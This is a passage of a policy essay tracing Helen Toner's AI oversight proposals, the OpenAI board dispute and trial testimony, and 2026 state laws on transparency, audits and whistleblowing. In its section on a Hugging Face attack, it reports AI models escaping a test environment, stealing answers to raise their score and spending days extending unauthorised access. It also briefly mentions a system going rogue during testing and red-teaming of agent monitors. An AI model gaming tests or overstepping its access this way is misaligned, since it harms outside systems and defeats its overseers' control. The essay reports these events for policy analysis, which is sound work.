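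Confidentiality may have made her answers milder than her views. She could discuss incentives freely but could hardly describe private conversations between Altman and the board. When she spoke of safety teams receiving a product just before its launch, she added that she was not referring to any specific incident at OpenAI. Her restraint therefore doesn't show whether she had anything worse to tell.

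### The dispute with the new board

Toner had been blunter that May on The TED AI Show, a podcast, where she said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had misinformed them about safety processes. In an essay for The Economist the same month, she and McCauley argued that OpenAI's attempt to govern itself had failed. They concluded that companies could not reliably resist profit incentives and that governments had to regulate them.

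Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after Altman's return, replied in The Economist that they did not accept these claims. They cited a review the new board had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. The firm concluded that the old board had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Taylor and Summers added that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in their months of dealing with him.

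The WilmerHale review is evidence that the board did not dismiss Altman over a dangerous product. The old board had not said that it did, and its statement in November 2023 was about candour. A chief executive who misreports which safety approvals he has obtained damages trust even if the product turns out to be safe. WilmerHale's conclusion and Toner's account can both be right about why the board acted, though they disagree about whether dismissal was warranted.

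OpenAI did not publish the review, which makes it harder to judge how much weight it deserves. The company released a summary, and the investigators briefed directors orally. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he believed every director who joined after his return had received a briefing. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Some board members told the reporters that questions about the review might require another investigation.

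### Evidence under oath

Much of the dispute then came before a federal court in Oakland, where Elon Musk, a co-founder and funder of OpenAI, accused Altman and the company of betraying its nonprofit mission. The trial began in April 2026. Toner said in video testimony that Altman's dismissal had no single cause. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her as describing a pattern of behaviour related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight".

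Murati gave the evidence that bears most directly on safety checks. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). She had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing" (quoted in Shopifreaks, 2026, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*).

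Murati's account makes Toner's more plausible, because two people in different positions say that Altman told them something untrue about the same safety process. It does not prove that Altman misled the board, since Murati was describing what he said to her.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had voted to dismiss Altman, confirmed that he wrote a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever later regretted his part in the dismissal and signed a letter supporting Altman's return. He testified that he signed it to keep the company from being destroyed, a reason that does not contradict his accusation.

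McCauley testified that Altman was not forthcoming enough with the board for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. She also said he had misled directors, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The article reports that after Toner published a paper implicitly criticising OpenAI's approach to safety, Altman falsely told another director that McCauley wanted Toner removed. Shivon Zilis, a former director, supported one of Toner's podcast claims, testifying that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without first informing the board, according to California Insider.

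Most of these witnesses had some reason to be hostile. Toner and McCauley lost their seats when Altman returned, Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies of their own, and Zilis is Musk's companion. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) also describes how Musk's lawyers used the testimony to attack Altman's credibility. But the witnesses testified under penalty of perjury, and Sutskever had put his accusations in writing while he still worked at OpenAI. Altman denied that he was dishonest and told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

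The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's turn from a nonprofit into a profit-making company, so the jury did not have to decide whether Altman had told Murati or the board the truth about safety approvals.

The trial also produced an argument for commercial pressure. OpenAI gets much of its computing power through deals with Microsoft, and a lawyer asked Campbell, a witness who had stressed the importance of safety work, whether developing AI required that computing power. She agreed that commercial products did, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). That may be true if the mission is to make AI safe, but it is harder to believe if OpenAI has to build the most advanced systems itself. In that case, commercial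 money pays for the work that OpenAI's safety checks are supposed to govern, while also weakening those checks.

### OpenAI's internal checks in 2026

OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, after Toner had left the board. On 16 September, the day before she testified, it announced that this would become an independent committee of the board with the power to delay a release. Such a committee is in a stronger position than the Deployment Safety Board was, because it answers to the directors and Microsoft has no part in it. But it is still an internal guardrail, and according to Farrow and Marantz, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the for-profit company's board in the spring of 2026.

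In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the nonprofit's board to serve on the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

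Christiano said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and he was encouraged by how seriously the other members took the problem. He also wanted the rest of the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. By that standard, his appointment is a promising sign but not much evidence, since a committee with expert members can still give way when a launch is at stake.

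Less than a month later David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in The Atlantic. He said his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but he thought OpenAI was not taking enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next". He pointed to its failure to stop one of its AI systems from going rogue during testing. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

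Robinson's complaint closely resembles what Toner and Saunders said in 2024, and he had seen the company much more recently. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, also reports that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. That is the best recent evidence against the idea that OpenAI always puts launch dates ahead of safety. But OpenAI chose the tests itself, and no law would have stopped it from choosing easier ones.

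## What has become of the policies Toner asked Congress to adopt?

Most of the six proposals came from an article that Toner published three weeks before the hearing with Zachary Arnold, a lawyer and colleague at CSET. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, argued that two camps that both wanted AI regulated were wasting their effort fighting each other. The "doomers" feared that AI might one day escape human control, while the "ethicists" worried about harm it was already doing, such as surveillance. Arnold and Toner looked for measures that each camp could support for its own reasons. These did not include whistleblower protection, which Toner added for the Senate.

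Congress has not enacted the package. Two states, the AI companies and lately the White House have each supplied parts of it.

| Proposal | What it would do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency requirements | Make developers disclose tests, risks, internal use and incidents | Laws in California and New York, no general federal law |
| Measurement and safety research | Pay for better tests and safer systems | A federal testing centre, without a firm basis in statute |
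| Third-party audits | Have licensed outsiders check companies' claims | Voluntary access on terms the companies agree to |
| Whistleblower protection | Protect people who report dangers that break no law | Partial protection in California, a bill in the Senate |
| Technical expertise | Help agencies hire and keep specialists | Cuts in 2025, then a new recruitment scheme |
| Clearer liability | Settle who pays when AI causes harm | Mostly up to the courts |

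### Transparency requirements

AI companies know far more about their systems than the officials who might regulate them. Toner wanted developers of high-stakes systems to disclose their training data, test results, risk management, incidents and internal deployments (their use of their own models, sometimes before release). She also wanted them to disclose their safety cases, the written arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She argued that this information would let lawmakers notice when AI had advanced enough to need stricter rules.

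Toner's most concrete request was that Congress write into statute reporting duties like those in a rule the Commerce Department had proposed six days before the hearing. The rule would have required companies training the largest models to report every quarter on their training plans, security and safety tests. Congress did not pass such a statute, which a president could not have revoked. The proposed rule rested instead on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

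California and New York have passed laws instead. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, 2024). A year later he signed a narrower and less demanding one, SB 53. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

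SB 53 also covers some of what happens before release by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its most advanced public model and a stronger one it had not yet cleared for release had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had given the models a series of hard cybersecurity problems, and that the models sought a high score by stealing the answers. Once inside Hugging Face's systems, they took thousands of actions over several days to extend their access.

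Toner pointed out that the public knew about the attack only because both companies chose to disclose it. She wrote that no policy on frontier AI would have required OpenAI to tell even a government agency. She is probably right about SB 53, which counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The law has a separate category for models that deceive their developers, and a lawyer might try to argue that the attack falls under it.

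By then the White House had in effect begun to require safety tests before companies released their most capable models. Toner thought release was the wrong moment to focus on, because companies use their newest models heavily long before releasing them. She proposed running the same tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on each company's best models. Over the longer run, she suggested borrowing from other industries: resident examiners like those who work for regulators inside large banks, containment standards like those for dangerous pathogens, and mandatory incident reports.

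OpenAI had supplied some evidence for her view the day before it disclosed the attack. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed, and that the company paused access to the model. This supports Toner's claim about where the danger lies, but it also raises doubts about her remedy, because tests that miss a problem before release may also miss it when a company runs them every quarter.

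Compulsory incident reporting can only cover incidents that companies notice. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice the attack until after someone had notified the FBI. A reporting rule would therefore need to come with some duty to monitor models in use.

Toner also wanted OpenAI to share far more detail about the attack itself so that others could learn from it, she told Fortune (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). LawAI, a legal research group that later put Toner on a panel about such failures, notes that Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced serious failures to contain AI agents.

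### Measurement and expertise

Arnold and Toner had complained that measures of AI's abilities and risks were so unstandardised that a marketing team could pick the flattering ones. Much of the published safety evidence came from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour from a model. Red-teaming can find problems, but it does not produce a measurement that others can repeat. Toner asked Congress to fund better methods through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other science agencies.

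When Toner testified in 2024, NIST already housed the AI Safety Institute, which had just agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. She welcomed the agreement but said its success would depend on details such as timing and access. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and kept the testing work. That work has drawn some criticism, including an April 2026 AI policy newsletter headlined *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer).

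The government has gone further than Toner asked on one point. At a House Judiciary Committee hearing in May 2025, Representative Thomas Massie asked her whether companies should be required to collaborate with the government, including on this testing. "No, most likely not," she said. Just over a year later, the White House was in effect requiring tests. But the requirement is informal and could be dropped as easily as Biden's order was.

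The government also needs people who can run and interpret such tests. At the 2024 hearing, Harris said government pay still had to rise, and Mitchell mentioned million-dollar pay packages at large technology companies. Toner thought salaries were only part of the problem. In Hendrix's transcript, she said she knew several talented people who wanted government jobs but found the hiring process impossible, and that those who got in had to work on very old computers. In 2025 the administration closed 18F, a team of government technologists, and then announced the Tech Force, a program to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies for two years.

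### Third-party audits

An auditor can examine a company's confidential information and tell the public whether the company's claims are true. Toner wanted the law to require audits of some AI systems, and a federal authority to license the auditors. She and Arnold had taken the idea from finance, where the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the firms that audit listed companies. They also suggested that federal agencies buy certain AI systems only if an auditor had certified them.

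No such federal authority exists. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to hire any. Companies have let assessors in voluntarily, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company does so because outside assessments can confirm its safety claims and catch blind spots.

Some of this work resembles an audit. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used non-public material to review Anthropic's argument that catastrophic risk from automated research with its models was very low. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's website.

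The terms of access can weaken the result, though. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. METR disclosed this at the top of its post, but readers could not tell what, if anything, OpenAI had asked it to change.

Outside evaluators' terms improved in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to resident bank examiners, the model Toner had suggested in July. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.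 Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These assessors can look at what Toner most wanted outsiders to see. METR has published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic that October, and a brief investigation of how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack. But comparing these assessors to bank examiners overstates their independence. A bank examiner works for a regulator, and the bank cannot choose the examiner, negotiate the scope or end the arrangement. AI companies can do all three, and a company with something to hide can refuse to be assessed.

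### The gap in whistleblower law

American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, such as securities fraud. Few rules govern how a company tests or releases an AI model, so a company that rushes its safety tests may be acting dangerously without breaking any law. An employee who reports this may have no protection from being fired, or from being sued for revealing confidential information.

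Even employees who might be protected cannot easily find out in advance whether they are. Toner told the hearing that potential whistleblowers had to guess whether a problem was financial enough for the Securities and Exchange Commission to cover them. Mitchell described such a person as alone against a rich company and its lawyers. The exit agreements had made the risk worse for former OpenAI employees.

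Toner said the need for whistleblower protection was tied to the lack of other rules. It follows that safety regulation would itself provide some of that protection. If the law requires a company to follow its published safety plan, an employee who reports that it hasn't is reporting a violation. Reports of new dangers would remain unprotected until lawmakers had written rules about them, which is why Saunders wanted protection for anyone who reports a suspected risk to society. He also wanted a designated government contact who could understand the report and act on it.

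Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would do much of this. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law, and they could not sign that protection away. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, urged Congress to pass it. It had not become law by then, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

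SB 53 already protects employees in California who report a catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who found a problem might not be protected.

### Liability

When an AI system causes harm, the fault may lie with the company that built the model, the business that added it to a product, or the person who used it. Toner told Senator John Kennedy that it was very unclear how the law should divide responsibility among them. The nearest precedent was software security, where she said many experts think liability has not worked well.

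In her credit card example, a clear liability rule led banks to make cards safer without telling them how. Developers might respond the same way if they knew they would pay for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Liability would work less well for a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

In *Adam Thierer Testimony*, Thierer (2025), of the free-market think tank R Street Institute, told a House subcommittee that existing law was enough because consumer protection, civil rights, product defect and common law already apply to AI. He is right that these laws apply, but that leaves open Toner's question about which company in the chain should pay. Courts can decide that case by case, but only after people have been harmed. In September 2025, Senators Durbin and Hawley, who had both taken part in the 2024 hearing, introduced a bill to apply product liability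 to AI systems.

### How the proposals changed

Toner again recommended transparency, outside checks and whistleblower protection when she testified in May 2025 and April 2026, but her lists of recommendations no longer included liability or federal hiring. Both hearings were about the theft of American technology, so she may have left these out because of the subject rather than because she had changed her mind.

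When Representative Jamie Raskin read out Toner's 2024 list of things companies should disclose, she told him she would not necessarily keep training data on it. She also said companies should publish the goals or specifications they train their models to follow, such as how to weigh free speech against avoiding hate speech. OpenAI and Anthropic already did this voluntarily.

The larger addition concerned company security. Toner told the Senate that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and that in April 2026 hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American companies. She asked Congress to press AI companies to protect themselves better and to remove legal disincentives to doing so. Companies already share some information about attacks, but their lawyers advise them to limit it for fear of antitrust claims, so she wanted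 the Justice Department to clarify what they may share. She also thought state employment law might discourage companies from vetting and monitoring staff who handle their most sensitive secrets. She warned against turning this into a campaign against foreign researchers, on whom American AI depends heavily.

Internal deployment was just one item on Toner's 2024 list. By 2026 she was asking for data on how far companies had automated their own research, the subject of *When AI Builds AI*. OpenAI has since accepted the principle that the public needs to understand how AI is driving research inside frontier companies. It said so when it announced that it had built an automated research intern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

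Toner had also come to rely less on new laws. She told the Senate that Congress could ask companies whether they were keeping their voluntary commitments, and that the government could compel disclosure under the Defense Production Act. Biden's order had used the same act to require reporting, so a president could restore that requirement without Congress.

### Trade secrets and the cost of rules

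Representative Issa's objection, that disclosure would give trade secrets to foreign rivals, has a sound legal basis. Mohr (2025), in *Written Testimony of Christopher A. Mohr*, defined a trade secret as any information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Mohr, who heads a software industry association, listed algorithms, training data and training methods among AI companies' secrets, along with "negative know-how", meaning knowledge of which experiments failed.

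Toner argued that the information she wants barely overlaps with such secrets, and that different parts of it should go to different recipients. Companies could tell the public how they manage risks, but give the government their results on cyberattacks or biological weapons. An auditor could check the most sensitive claims at the company's offices, under a non-disclosure agreement.

Toner and Mohr disagree less than their positions suggest. Mohr warned against compulsory, detailed disclosure of training data, which Toner no longer asks for. Negative know-how is harder to separate from safety information, because competitors may learn from an honest incident report what not to try. That is a reason to send some reports to a regulator or an auditor instead of publishing them, but not to keep them from everyone.

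John Villasenor, a professor at UCLA, told the May 2025 hearing that giving such information to the government was dangerous too. Biden's order would have made companies describe how they protected their models, and he said a database of those descriptions would become a target list for hackers. Toner's later testimony contains a partial answer. The secrets are already on company computers, where spies can try to steal them, and another copy on a classified government system might add little risk. Even so, Villasenor's example is a good reason not to collect details of companies' defences without a clear use for them.

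Thierer's main concern was the burden on innovation. State and federal lawmakers had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, and he asked Congress to imagine an entrepreneur in a garage facing hundreds of different definitions and compliance rules. He wanted a moratorium on state AI regulation, like the one Congress placed on certain internet taxes in 1998.

Toner agreed that some rules would do harm. She told the House subcommittee that a checklist of 12 steps written by a government committee would soon be out of date, whereas a duty to disclose does not restrict how a company builds anything. Concern for garage entrepreneurs is also a poor argument against SB 53, since they don't train models large enough for it to cover. Thierer has a better case against conflicting state laws, but a single federal disclosure law would solve that problem as well as a moratorium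 would.

### Federal override and the next Congress

The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, though the order could not itself repeal them. In April 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who favours a national standard, was preparing an AI bill, but Transformer reported that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from the same state, had declined to co-sponsor it.

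Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Transformer judged after the election that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Trump said that month that he didn't mind guardrails, then told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". He might be more willing to sign a disclosure law than one requiring the licensing that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023.

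In 2024, Toner also wanted oversight that the government could tighten as AI advanced. She modeled this on the "if-then commitments" in companies' own safety policies, which require more safeguards once a model develops certain dangerous abilities. In September 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill to have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI systems, which could help the government know when to tighten the rules. No federal law yet specifies what should happen when a model develops such abilities.

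The new Congress can get information without the president's signature. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas that a committee could use to ask how companies test and use their unreleased models.
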